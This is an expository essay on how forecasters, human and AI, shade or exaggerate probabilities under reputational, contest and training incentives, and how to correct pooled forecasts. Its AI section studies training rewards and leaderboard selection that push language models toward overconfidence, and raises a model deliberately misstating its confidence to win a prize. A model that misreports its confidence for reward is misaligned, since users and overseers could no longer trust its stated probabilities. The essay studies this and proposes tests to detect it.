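The economists Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen developed a theory of each. In their theory of reputation, clients compare the forecast with what happened and infer how good the forecaster's private information was. Suppose everyone starts out expecting 2% inflation, and a forecaster has equally reliable private evidence that points to 4%. The honest forecast is 3%. A client who assumes honesty will infer that the evidence pointed to 4%, and later judge the forecaster by how close 4% was to actual inflation. But the forecaster expects 3% inflation, so would prefer the client to think the evidence pointed to 3%. Reporting 2.5% achieves this. In general, if an honest forecast moves a fraction λ of the way from the consensus to the private evidence, this misreported forecast moves only λ² of the way.

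Shading works only on clients who expect honesty. Clients who expect shading correct for it, which gives the forecaster a reason to shade further. Ottaviani and Sørensen find that when clients understand the incentives, forecasts end up imprecise instead of biased towards the consensus. A forecaster might credibly convey that inflation will be above 2%, but not by how much. For someone pooling forecasts, this imprecision is worse than a steady bias, because a slope can correct the bias but can't restore the missing detail.

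In one theory of contests where only the closest forecast wins, forecasters put too much weight on their private evidence. A forecast near the consensus competes with many similar forecasts, any of which could be closer to the truth. An unusual forecast is less likely to be right, but it has fewer close rivals when it is.

Economists have tested whether herding or exaggeration is stronger. Close agreement among forecasts is weak evidence of herding, since honest forecasters who read the same news will also agree. A better test compares each forecast with both the earlier consensus and the outcome. If forecasters are honest, forecasts above the consensus should be too high about as often as too low. If they herd, the outcome will tend to lie further from the consensus than their forecasts do, and if they exaggerate, it will tend to lie closer. Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) applied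 a test of this kind to stock analysts and found that they exaggerated, overshooting in the direction of their private information.

Whether a forecaster gains by misreporting also depends on career stage and employer. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced stock analysts stayed closer to the consensus than experienced ones and were more likely to lose their jobs after bold forecasts, even at the same level of accuracy. Lamont (2002) found that economic forecasters made more radical forecasts as they grew older and more established. Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) studied 20 years of forecasts of US output and found that forecasters strayed further from the consensus in industries where employers had more to gain from publicity.

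Neither herding nor exaggeration is the rule among professional forecasters. Stock analysts seem to exaggerate on average, but those with the least secure jobs are more cautious. These studies cover forecasts of earnings and economic growth, not probabilities, so they are better evidence about the direction of the distortion than about a value of b.

| Incentive | Direction of distortion | Who distorts most |
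|---|---|---|
| Payment proportional to a proper score | None | Nobody |
| Score plus a bonus for beating a rival | Towards 0 or 1 | Those who care most about the bonus |
| A single prize, for a forecaster who is behind or has many rivals | Towards 0 or 1, sometimes against the forecaster's own belief | Weaker forecasters, and strong ones in a crowded field |
| A single prize, for a forecaster who is ahead | Towards the rivals' forecasts | The leader |
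| A single prize, with questions that share a hidden factor | Towards one outcome of that factor on every related question | Those who need luck to win |
| A reputation for good information | Towards the consensus, or less precise | Those with the least secure jobs |
| Publicity for being right when others are wrong | Away from the consensus | Established forecasters, and those whose employers gain most from publicity |

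## Do AI forecasters distort their confidence?

A language model's forecasts can be more or less confident than its information supports, even though the model has no career to protect. Controlled experiments show that training sometimes rewards the wrong level of confidence. A developer can also choose a system because its misplaced confidence happened to produce good results. Finally, the developer, or in principle the model, can misstate a probability on purpose.

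### Which rewards favor honest probabilities

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the reward for a forecast r is the probability it gave to what happened, which is r if the event happens and 1 − r if it doesn't. For a model that believes p, the expected reward is

pr + (1 − p)(1 − r) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)r.

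This is a straight line in r that rises if p is above ½ and falls if p is below ½, so the best report is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. With a belief of 0.70, reporting 1 scores 0.70 on average and reporting 0.70 scores 0.58. The negative Brier score doesn't reward this exaggeration, because its expected value is highest at r = p.

A reward for correct answers creates the same problem if a model draws its answer at random from its own stated probabilities. The expected reward is the probability the model gave the correct option, which is highest when that probability is 1. *SanSi* (2026) describes a simple fix, which is to subtract the probability the model gave its chosen answer. If that probability was 0.90, the reward is 0.10 for a correct answer and −0.90 for a wrong one. On average, training with this reward moves the model in the same direction as training on the Brier score.

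Reasoning models usually write an answer instead of sampling one. The standard reward depends only on whether that answer is right, so it doesn't penalize a model for stating too much confidence.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how this reward affects confidence. They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the answer was often uncertain. One version received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The other received the same reward minus the squared gap between its stated confidence and that 1 or 0. Calibration error is again the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers.

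| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Correctness training seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA only because it raised accuracy. The trained model was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model that always gave 100% confidence would get. Its calibration error also matched its error rate on the other tests. If the untrained model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 93%, and correctness training raised it to about 100%.

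Adding the Brier term barely reduced accuracy. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which is still highest for the answer most likely to be right. Replacing the Brier term with a log score can remove this incentive. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while an answer certain to be wrong, given with a confidence of 0, would earn 0. The log score is safe for yes-or-no forecasts because the question fixes the event being forecast.

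### Five honest rewards, five different forecasters

Rewards that all favor honesty can still produce different levels of calibration. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, once with each of five proper scores as the reward. They tested the resulting models on 965 other questions.

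| Training reward | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.110 | 0.186 |
| Log | 0.043 | 0.165 |
| Beta(2,8), which stresses low probabilities | 0.045 | 0.168 |
| Spherical | 0.054 | 0.168 |
| Brier | 0.057 | 0.165 |
| Beta(8,8), which stresses probabilities near 50% | 0.095 | 0.173 |

The Beta(8,8) reward is proper, but it barely penalizes misreporting away from 50%. The penalty for a small error at 0.90 is less than a thousandth of the penalty for the same error at 0.50, so training has almost no signal to correct it. The results for the other four rewards are closer together, and most come from a single training run, so their order could easily change. The trained models also gave low probabilities far more often than the original model, and only 28.5% of the events happened. Some of the original model's calibration error was therefore probably the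 lean towards Yes found in other older models, rather than overconfidence in both directions.

### How GRPO can undo a proper score

A proper reward doesn't guarantee honest reports, because the training method can change the incentive. *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO) is a common method for training reasoning models. It samples several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with positive results more likely.

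The division causes the trouble. Suppose a model's sampled forecasts cluster closely around r. Under any smooth proper score, nudging the forecast up gains an amount proportional to 1 − r if the event happens and loses an amount proportional to r if it doesn't. With a belief of p, the two effects balance when

p(1 − r) = (1 − p)r,

which means r = p. But the standard deviation of the group's rewards is also proportional to 1 − r if the event happens and to r if it doesn't. Dividing by it makes the gain and the loss equally large, so that only their probabilities, p and 1 − p, matter. A model that believes 0.70 is then pushed upwards with a weight of 0.70 and downwards with a weight of 0.30, whatever it currently reports. The incentive is once again that of the linear reward, and the forecast drifts towards 1.

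Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that GRPO made forecasts overconfident in experiments with a log reward. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, each with its own probability, the model trained with GRPO forecast 1%, the lowest value allowed, for every kind with a probability below one half and 99%, the highest, for every other kind. The calibration error was 0.239, compared with 0.002 when they left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. Calibration error was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. Accuracy was almost the same, at 67% with the division and 68% without it, so checking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

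The same flaw appears in forecasts of world events. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GLM-4.5-Air to search for news and answer forecasting questions from Polymarket, most of which had several possible outcomes. The untrained model scored 0.731 on their version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. Training with a log reward improved the score to 0.687 without the division, but worsened it to 0.779 with the division. How often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct did not differ significantly.

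With a Brier reward, the scores were 0.673 without the division and 0.763 with it, but about half of that gap came from unusable outputs, which each got the worst possible score. The version with the division produced 121 of them, and the other produced only three. Unusable outputs distort the log-reward comparison less because both versions had about ten.

Ye and colleagues also show that with more than two outcomes, the division can flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes instead of sharpening the forecast. In their runs, it made forecasts too sharp. So knowing that a developer used GRPO, and with which reward, isn't enough to choose b.

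Subtracting the group's average does no such harm as long as each forecast's reward depends only on that forecast and the outcome. In *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that the incentive changes when an answer's reward also depends on the other answers, as with a bonus for diversity. GRPO then trains the model to produce answers that outscore the rest of the group. When they used such a reward to train a model to reproduce the spread of public opinion, sampling two answers at a time, the model collapsed onto the majority view. A developer who rewards a forecaster's samples for differing from one another could run into the same problem.

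### Selection by leaderboard

A developer who tests many variants of a forecaster and keeps the top scorer might end up selecting for exaggeration, even if no training run favors it and no variant intends it. Theory suggests that contests with many entrants reward gambles, and choosing a variant this way is such a contest.

The effect depends on whether the questions share a hidden factor. Suppose every event on a test has a probability of 75%, and a developer's variants have the same information but give forecasts between 0.60 and 0.90. The variant whose forecast is closest to the share of events that happen gets the best Brier score. With 100 independent questions, that share is typically within about four percentage points of 75%, so the winner might forecast 0.79 or 0.71. It is too confident about as often as it is too cautious, and a longer test reduces the error.

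Now suppose the 75% is an average over two equally likely election results, with each event having a 90% chance under one result and a 60% chance under the other. The winning forecaster will then have forecast close to 0.90 or 0.60, and almost never 0.75. Adding more questions makes this more certain. Selection therefore favors forecasters who committed to whatever turned out to be true, even when that meant being less confident, and their success may be a poor guide to how they will do on the next test.

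In an early version of ForecastBench, 509 of 6,402 questions asked whether a particular share price would rise, according to figures from its developers that Paleka and colleagues reproduce. A model that leaned towards Yes on all 509 would do well in any period when the whole market rose.

Paleka and colleagues warn of such bets but don't test whether leading systems rank highly because of them. They consider it unclear whether models make such bets at all, since models often give contradictory answers to related questions. That inconsistency is a good reason to doubt that models deliberately answer everything as if one candidate had won, but it is a weaker objection to selection, which needs only a slight lean in the same direction across many questions.

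Selection on luck would produce features that help in one season and not in the next. The caps in Metaculus' tournaments may be an example, since they were associated with higher scores in the autumn but not in the spring.

Leaderboards can also select for caution. If organizers sometimes record the wrong outcome, a log score punishes confident forecasts that were right. Paleka and colleagues work out the best cap for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, when those are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a share η of outcomes is recorded wrongly. The forecaster should keep its reports between t and 1 − t, where

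t = 2η/(1 + 2η).

Earlier work by Paleka and others found error rates of 1% to 5% when software looked up the answers, which would put the best lower limit on forecasts between 2% and 9%. A bot with such a limit sensibly forecasts how the question will be recorded, but its forecast is slightly too cautious about the event itself.

### Models that know what is at stake

A model might also report a different forecast because its prompt describes a reward. Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested 38 prompts on the same 100 ForecastBench questions with four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models couldn't search. Four prompts added a reason to do well, such as the offer of a tip or a statement that the forecast mattered to the user's career. The table compares them with a plain request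 and with two prompts that changed only how the model was asked to reason.

| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (percentage points) | Estimated change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 13.4 | – |
| Importance to the user's career | 13.4 | +0.004 |
| High personal stakes for the user | 14.2 | +0.004 |
| Scoring rule | 14.8 | +0.006 |
| Tip | 16.0 | +0.006 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 17.2 | −0.011 |
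| Bayesian reasoning | 19.9 | +0.030 |

The tip moved forecasts 2.6 points further from 50%, which for a typical forecast is like raising b by about a fifth. But a request for step-by-step reasoning, which mentioned no reward, moved them 3.8 points, so the shift after the tip could be an ordinary reaction to different wording. A tip for a good forecast also gives forecasters a reason to be accurate rather than to exaggerate.

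None of the four incentive prompts changed accuracy significantly, but this is weak evidence that reports stayed honest. A forecast that is off by ten points adds only 0.01 to the expected Brier score, which is about the smallest change the experiment could detect. The prompts also didn't mention a rival or a winner-take-all prize, so the experiment can't show whether a model would exaggerate to win a contest. Current models might react differently from those of 2024.

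### Comparing stated confidence with internal signals

If a model states 100% confidence while its internal activity points to 60%, the gap may look like deliberate distortion. Damani and colleagues looked for such a gap in the model they had trained only for correctness. They fitted a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal activity whether its answer is right. On HotpotQA, the probe's calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.37 for the model's stated confidence.

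That gap doesn't reveal a hidden belief, because Damani and colleagues fitted the probe to examples labeled right or wrong, from which it could learn that the model is right about 63% of the time. Assigning every answer a confidence of 0.63 would produce a Brier score of 0.233, slightly better than the probe's 0.24. The probe was also barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

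The probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them was more informative than its stated confidence. Given one right and one wrong answer, this probability was higher for the right one 72% of the time, compared with 50%, or chance, for stated confidence. However, the word probabilities were almost as overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.36, because the model had usually settled on an answer while reasoning. The stated confidence left out information that the word probabilities contained, but this does not imply concealment, since the training never rewarded the model for stating its confidence accurately.

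### Tests that could tell the causes apart

A record of forecasts and outcomes can't show why a member is overconfident, so an experimenter has to change one thing at a time. The first thing to control is the evidence, because a model offered a prize might search longer and find evidence that justifies more confidence.

Ye and colleagues tested how much of the benefit of training came from finding better articles and how much from forecasting better with the same articles. They saved the articles their model found before and after training, then had several models forecast from them without searching. With the same articles, the trained model scored 0.058 to 0.060 better than the untrained one. Switching to the articles found after training improved each model's score by only 0.011 to 0.016. Most of the benefit therefore came from better turning evidence into probabilities. That includes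 both better reading and better calibration, which this comparison doesn't separate.

To test for strategy, one would keep the model and the articles fixed and change only the incentive. Ye and colleagues' prompt told the model that a proper scoring rule would score it and that both overconfidence and hedging would cost it. An experimenter could replace that sentence with the rules of a contest. Every version should show the same rival forecasts, because these are evidence too. The theory of contests then gives different predictions for a strategic member and one that is merely miscalibrated:

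| Incentive in the prompt | Strategic member | Miscalibrated member |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in proportion to the Brier score | Reports its belief | Usual bias |
| One prize, and the member is narrowly behind | Moves away from the leader's forecast | Usual bias |
| One prize, and the member is ahead | Moves towards the runner-up's forecast | Usual bias |

The most useful comparison is between telling a forecaster it is ahead and telling it that it is behind, because the two prompts can be almost identical. A general reaction to the mention of prizes would move both sets of forecasts in the same direction, while a strategic response would move them in opposite directions. The experiment also doesn't require known outcomes, so it can use hundreds of open questions and finish in a day.

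Another approach is to ask for each forecast twice in separate sessions, once privately with payment by Brier score and once as a contest entry. Suppose a member gives 85% privately and 95% in the contest for events that happen 75% of the time. In log odds, the private forecast is 1.58 times as far from 50% as it should be, and the contest entry is 1.70 times as far as the private forecast. The first factor is miscalibration and the second is the response to the contest. Their product is b = 2.68. The second factor can be calculated as soon as both forecasts are in, but the first requires a record of outcomes.

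Neither experiment would detect selection, because a system that a developer chose for a bias that happened to score well gives the same answers whatever the prize. Researchers could test for selection by scoring the chosen system and the rejected variants on a later period. Variants trained in the same way should share the overconfidence if it came from training. If it came from selection, the chosen system should be more overconfident than the rejected variants, and its lead in score should shrink or disappear in the later period.

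Developers can also change a forecast after the model has produced it. Comparing the model's output with the submitted number would reveal any change but not the reason for it, because a developer may cap or rescale forecasts as an honest correction. There would be stronger evidence of deliberate distortion if a developer changed the adjustment when the prize rules changed but the model and questions stayed the same.

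A model that clearly responds to incentives may be trying to win, or it may be imitating what it learned from human writing, where contestants who are behind take risks. Either way, when its forecasts are pooled, a correction fitted under one set of rules will be wrong under another.

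## Correcting reports when the distortion can be estimated

If a member's reports stray from its beliefs in a steady way, its past forecasts and outcomes show by how much, and whoever pools the forecasts can undo the distortion. Dividing the report's log odds by the member's reporting slope b recovers the belief. For equally informed members and a 50% prior, the pooled log odds are

L = d × mean of (reported log odds / b),

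where d is the factor for honest members. If all members have the same b, the right factor for their raw reports is d/b, as before.

Suppose three members' noise has a correlation of 0.5, so that d = 1.5, and each believes the probability is 0.70. The right pooled forecast is then 0.78.

| Members | Each reports | Right factor for the reports | Pool if the factor stays at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (b = 1) | 0.70 | 1.5 | 0.78 |
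| Hedging (b = 0.5) | 0.60 | 3 | 0.65 |
| Exaggerating (b = 2) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

Keeping the old factor adds 0.016 to the expected Brier score if the members hedge and 0.021 if they exaggerate. Both are several times the 0.005 that Sevilla gained by extremizing Metaculus forecasts away from 50%. If the members exaggerate, a plain average is much better than the old factor, since the average of 0.84 is only six points too high.

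### Members with different slopes

A single factor can't correct the reports of members that distort by different amounts. Suppose the same three members have slopes of 0.5, 1 and 2, and believe the probability is 0.70, 0.70 and 0.30. The mean of their believed log odds is 0.28, and multiplying it by 1.5 gives the right probability, 0.60.

Their reports are 0.60, 0.70 and 0.16. The only member that doubts the event also exaggerates, so it outweighs the other two, and the log-odds mean of the reports is 0.46. A factor of 1.29 would be right whenever all three members have the same belief, because their slopes average 1.17 and 1.5/1.17 = 1.29. Here the members' beliefs differ, and that factor gives 0.45. No positive factor can help, because multiplying log odds by a positive number never moves a forecast across 50%.

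Dividing each report by its own slope fixes this. It is the same as multiplying the members' reports by 2, 1 and 0.5 before averaging, so the hedger's report gets four times the weight of the exaggerator's. Weighting members by accuracy alone would produce these coefficients only by coincidence.

Individual slopes matter most when members disagree. If they usually agree, one fitted factor does nearly as well and needs far less data.

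### Correct, then weight, then extremize

The best order is to correct each member first, then set the weights, then fit one factor for the pool. Weights should come after the correction because, as an earlier example showed, exaggeration can keep a member's score from reflecting its better information.

After the correction, the members also need less weighting than their scores suggest. A well-informed member's log odds are already further from zero, so they move the mean more without extra weight. If the members' evidence is independent given the outcome, the right pool sums their log odds with equal coefficients, however much their accuracy differs.

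Weights are still needed for overlapping evidence. Take two calibrated members whose signals have strengths μ₁ and μ₂, measured against noise of equal size, and whose noise has a correlation of ρ. In the Gaussian model, the coefficient on the first member's log odds is

(1 − ρμ₂/μ₁) / (1 − ρ²),

and swapping the subscripts gives the second member's. If ρ = 0.5 and the first signal is twice as strong as the second, the coefficients are 1 and 0. The weaker member should then be ignored, because its signal is just half the stronger member's signal plus unrelated noise.

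The pooled factor comes last because its right value depends on every earlier step. Suppose an organizer fits a factor of 3 to the three hedgers' raw reports and later corrects each member's report to 0.70. Keeping the factor of 3 would then correct for hedging twice and give a pooled forecast of 0.93 instead of 0.78.

When the base rate isn't 50%, each member's correction also needs an intercept. With αᵢ and βᵢ as member i's intercept and slope, rᵢ as its reported log odds, ℓ₀ as the base rate's log odds and weights that sum to 1, the whole procedure is

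L = ℓ₀ + d × Σ wᵢ(αᵢ + βᵢrᵢ − ℓ₀).

The intercept α also shows whether a member hedges towards 50% or towards the base rate. With a base rate of 33% and b = 0.5, a member that believes 0.40 reports 0.45 if it hedges towards 50% and 0.36 if it hedges towards the base rate. β is 2 in both cases, but α is 0 in the first and 0.71 in the second.

The organizer can use the final extremizing factor to check the corrections. Calibrated members need a factor above 1, so a factor clearly below 1 suggests that the corrections failed, perhaps because the members' slopes have changed since the organizer fitted them.

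### Estimating a member's slope

Fitting Platt scaling to a member's own record by logistic regression gives estimates of its α and β. If the member's beliefs are calibrated, β estimates 1/b, the number by which to multiply its reports. A fitted β of 0.5 then means the member exaggerates with b = 2. Researchers have widely used this kind of straight line in log odds to correct distorted individual forecasts, according to *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* (2022).

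Medical statisticians call β the calibration slope and use it to check models that predict disease. Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, derive its standard error. If half of n reports have log odds of ℓ and half have −ℓ, and the member is honest, their formula reduces to

standard error = 1 / (ℓ√(np(1 − p))),

where p is the probability with log odds ℓ.

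| Where the reports are | Standard error with 100 reports | Reports needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.50 | 2,530 |
| 27% and 73% | 0.23 | 510 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.15 | 230 |
| 1% and 99% | 0.22 | 480 |

Reports near 50% are of little use for estimating the slope, because halving or doubling their log odds barely changes the probability. Very extreme reports are hard to use because so few of them turn out wrong. Out of 100 honest reports at 1% and 99%, only one should be wrong on average, so the estimate depends on whether none, one or three were wrong.

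With 100 reports near 27% and 73%, the 95% interval for an honest member's β runs from 0.56 to 1.44, which corresponds to b from 1.79 down to 0.69. A season of about 100 questions is therefore too short to distinguish an honest member from one that exaggerates by half.

Real forecasts are more spread out, but estimating the slope precisely still takes a lot of data. Riley and colleagues work through a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot that 22% of the patients had. Estimating the slope to within about 0.1 either way takes 2,407 patients, far more than the usual rule of thumb of 100 patients with the condition and 100 without. By the same formula, 100 patients would give a standard error of 0.25.

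A lean towards Yes is also hard to measure. If a member's forecasts average 40% and 33 of 100 events happen, the ratio of actual to expected events is 0.83, with an interval of 0.62 to 1.09. The interval includes 1, so the apparent lean could easily be chance.

Correcting reports with a poorly estimated slope can do more harm than good. For the three members who believe 0.70, if the slope used to correct them is typically off by 23%, the error adds about 0.0024 to the expected Brier score. Leaving their reports uncorrected adds 0.0016 if the true slope b is 1.2 and 0.008 if it is 1.5, so correction helps only in the second case. As a rough rule, a member's reports should be corrected only if the member's slope probably differs from 1 by more than the standard error of its estimate.

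An organizer who can run a language model directly can estimate its distortion without waiting for a season to end, by having it answer several hundred questions that resolved after its training cutoff. But the model's searches may turn up the answers, and a slope estimated this way doesn't measure any changes the model's developer makes to its forecasts when there is a prize.

### Partial pooling and held-out questions

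When each member's record is short, its slope can borrow from the others'. *Partial pooling* moves each fitted slope towards the group's average, and moves it further when the member's own record is less reliable:

corrected slope = group average + τ²/(τ² + s²) × (fitted slope − group average).

Here s is the standard error of the member's slope and τ is the standard deviation of the members' true slopes. Suppose the group average is 1, τ is 0.2 and one member has a fitted slope of 0.6. With 100 reports near 27% and 73%, s is 0.23 and the slope to use is 0.83. With 510 such reports, the slope to use is 0.68. A member with no record gets the group average.

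The fitted slopes give an estimate of τ. If their standard deviation is 0.30 and a typical standard error is 0.23, then τ is about √(0.30² − 0.23²) = 0.19. This estimate is probably too low when all the members answered the same questions, because an unlucky run of outcomes shifts all the slopes together, which adds to each standard error but not to the differences between members.

The group used to calculate an average slope should consist of members that have a reason to distort their confidence in similar ways, such as versions of one model with the same training, or bots from a developer who applies the same adjustment to all of them. Moving an overconfident model's slope towards the average of cautious models would undo part of the correction it needs.

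An organizer also has to test any set of slopes on questions not used to fit it. Riley and colleagues point out that a standard regression always has a calibration slope of exactly 1 on the data used to fit it. On new data the slope is often below 1, because the regression partly fit noise. If an organizer fits the members' corrections and then the pooled factor on the same questions, the factor will tend to be too high.

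One remedy is to divide the record into parts, perhaps five. The organizer corrects the reports in each part with slopes fitted on the other four, then fits the weights and the extremizing factor to the corrected reports. Questions about the same election or share price should go in the same part, because otherwise the test data are not independent of the data used for fitting. The organizer should also keep a later period for a final test against simpler rules, including a plain log-odds mean with one fitted factor.

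### What a pooled record leaves open

Separating hedging from unshared information requires the members' individual records as well as the pooled one, because a member's own slope doesn't depend on what the others know. If three members each have a slope of 1 and their pool needs an extremizing factor of 1.5, the factor comes from unshared information. If each has a slope of 1.5 and the pool needs the same factor, the members are hedging and have no unshared information.

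Whether the members are honest or are copies of one hedger matters when the membership changes, as well as when the rules change. Suppose two of the three members fail to answer a question and the third reports 0.70. If the members are honest, the right forecast is 0.70, because there is no other evidence to combine. If they are copies of one hedger, it is 0.78. Expanding the ensemble from three members to ten raises the right extremizing factor from 1.5 to 1.82 for honest members, but the factor stays at 1.5 for the hedging copies.

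A slope below 1 in a member's record could come from strategy, honest overconfidence or random error, and the record alone doesn't show which. The cause doesn't matter for correcting that member's reports if it stays constant. But averaging already removes much of the random error, so a pool of members individually corrected for it will be too cautious. A final extremizing factor fitted to outcomes makes up for this, while one calculated from ρ may not.

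### Revising reports from competitors

When there are too few outcomes to fit a slope, a decision maker can instead correct reports using the forecasters' known incentives. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* shows how to revise competitive forecasters' reports and stay calibrated. The decision maker works out what a forecaster would report under each possible belief, finds the belief that matches the actual report, and then treats that belief as ordinary evidence.

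The earlier example of a forecaster who puts a weight of θ on beating an honest rival is simple enough to reverse. That forecaster multiplies the belief's distance from 50% by 1/(1 − 2θ), so

belief = ½ + (1 − 2θ)(report − ½).

At θ = 0.2, a report of 0.75 means a belief of 0.65. Suppose the honest rival reports 0.60. Since the two have independent evidence and the base rate is 50%, multiplying their odds gives the correct pooled forecast, 0.74. Without correcting the 0.75, the result would be 0.82.

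Everyone who believes 0.80 or more reports 1, so a report of 1 doesn't reveal the exact belief. But beliefs in the example are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so those above 0.80 average 0.90, and the decision maker should read a report of 1 as 0.90. This keeps the decision maker calibrated. Not knowing where between 0.80 and 1 the belief lies adds only about 0.0013 to the expected Brier score for a single forecaster.

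The correction depends on whether the rival also exaggerates. If so, the multiplier falls from 1.67 to 1.37, and a report of 0.75 corresponds to a belief of 0.68 instead of 0.65. The correction also has no single slope in log odds. When the rival is honest, the slope b is about 1.7 for beliefs near 50% and 3.1 for a belief of 0.79, which becomes a report of 0.98. Correcting that report with b = 2 would give 0.88 instead of 0.79.

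In practice nobody knows θ, so this method avoids the uncertainty of a short record but introduces uncertainty about the forecasters' motives. I would use it mainly to choose a starting value for the slopes, then estimate them from the record as it grows. The paper also proposes joint scoring rules, based on sharing business among the forecasters, that make honesty each forecaster's best choice again, so their reports need no correction.

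### When a competitive crowd's average is better

*The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* (2013) had earlier found that competition can improve a crowd's average when a prize goes to whoever gives the closest estimate of an uncertain quantity. The size of the improvement depends on how much of the forecasters' evidence is private.

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Pfeifer (2011) gave the formulas in a talk with the same title. Let the shared evidence, including everyone's starting assumptions, be worth m observations and each forecaster's private evidence n. An honest forecaster gives the private evidence a weight of n/(m + n). In a very large contest with n no greater than 1, the equilibrium weight is

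w = (√(n² + 4nm(m + 1)) − n) / 2m.

Suppose many forecasters predict next month's sales. They share evidence that points to 100 and is worth two observations, and each also has one private observation. The true long-run average is 120. The honest weight on private evidence is 1/3, so a forecaster whose private observation is 130 should forecast 110. In the contest, this weight, w, is 1, so the same forecaster reports 130. The private observations average 120, so the mean forecast is about 107 if everyone is honest and 120 if everyone competes. The honest mean is too low because every honest forecast includes the error in the shared evidence, and a plain average doesn't cancel it.

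Over many such cases, the competitive crowd's mean squared error is 18% lower, although individual forecasts are 50% worse because each now depends on one noisy observation. Lichtendahl and colleagues warn firms against running such a contest and then punishing people for poor individual forecasts. Weighting forecasters by the accuracy of their contest entries would be much the same mistake.

The advantage shrinks when private evidence is plentiful. When honest forecasters have ten private observations each, they give those observations a weight of 10/12, and competition lowers the crowd's error by only 1.4%. Once n exceeds 1, private signals are so similar that forecasters ignore the shared evidence and add random noise to stand out. This noise averages out in a large crowd but would remain in a small ensemble's average.

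The comparison also uses a plain average of honest forecasts as its baseline. An organizer who knows that the shared evidence points to 100 can take the honest mean of 107 and triple its distance from 100, which also gives 120. Doing the same to the competitive mean would give 160.

Small contests may not push forecasts away from shared information at all. Peker (2022), in *Incentives for self-extremized expert judgments to alleviate the shared-information problem*, asked people to predict the number of heads in 100 flips of a biased coin. Everyone saw the same ten sample flips, and the contestants each saw ten more of their own. They competed in groups of ten for a prize of £18. Contestants strayed from the honest forecast more often than people paid for their own accuracy, but about as often towards the shared flips as away from them. On average, their forecasts moved 0.2 points closer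 to the shared flips than those of the people paid for accuracy, with a standard error of 0.7.

Peker explains that ties are rare in small groups, so contestants have less reason to stand out. An organizer of a ten-member ensemble therefore can't count on competition to correct the average. Paying people for the accuracy of the group's average worked better. In groups with one informed member and nine who saw only the shared flips, the informed members moved their forecasts 3.4 points further towards their private evidence than people paid for their own accuracy did. Few of them did so consistently, and most adjustments in a related experiment were smaller than ideal.

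If a developer trains models on the score of their pooled forecast, the models might learn to exaggerate their private evidence to improve the pool. Each model would then look overconfident on its own, and correcting its forecasts without refitting the pool's extremizing factor would remove the improvement.

### Where inversion fails

Dividing by b doesn't work for reports of 0 or 1, whose log odds are infinite. Replacing 1 with 0.999 or 0.99 makes the division possible, but the result depends heavily on which replacement is used. With b = 2, 0.999 becomes 0.97 and 0.99 becomes 0.91. It is better to treat these reports as a separate category and correct them using the member's record. If a member has reported 1 on 40 questions and 36 of the events happened, a report of 1 from that member should be read as about 0.90. The same approach works for a bot whose forecasts are capped at 0.95, since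 a report at the cap could come from any belief above it.

Strong hedging is hard to reverse because the correction magnifies small errors. Suppose a member hedges with b = 0.25 and rounds its reports to the nearest 0.05. A report of 0.60 could then come from any belief between 0.77 and 0.88. As b approaches zero, every report approaches 0.50 and the member's beliefs can no longer be recovered from its reports.

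A slope that changes with a forecaster's standing causes larger errors. For example, a contestant whose beliefs are always 0.73 or 0.27 might exaggerate with b = 2 while behind and hedge with b = 0.5 while ahead. If the contestant spends equal time behind and ahead, a regression on the whole record gives β = 0.60.

| Position | Belief | Report | After correction with β = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
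| Ahead | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The correction improves forecasts made while the contestant is behind and worsens those made while it is ahead. Since contest standings are often public, an organizer can make the slope depend on the gap to the leader at the time of each report. Estimating two slopes instead of one takes about twice as long a record for the same precision.

Hedging towards rivals needs a different formula. If a member's reported log odds are a mixture of its own and the consensus, with a share h for the consensus, then

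believed log odds = (reported log odds − h × consensus log odds) / (1 − h).

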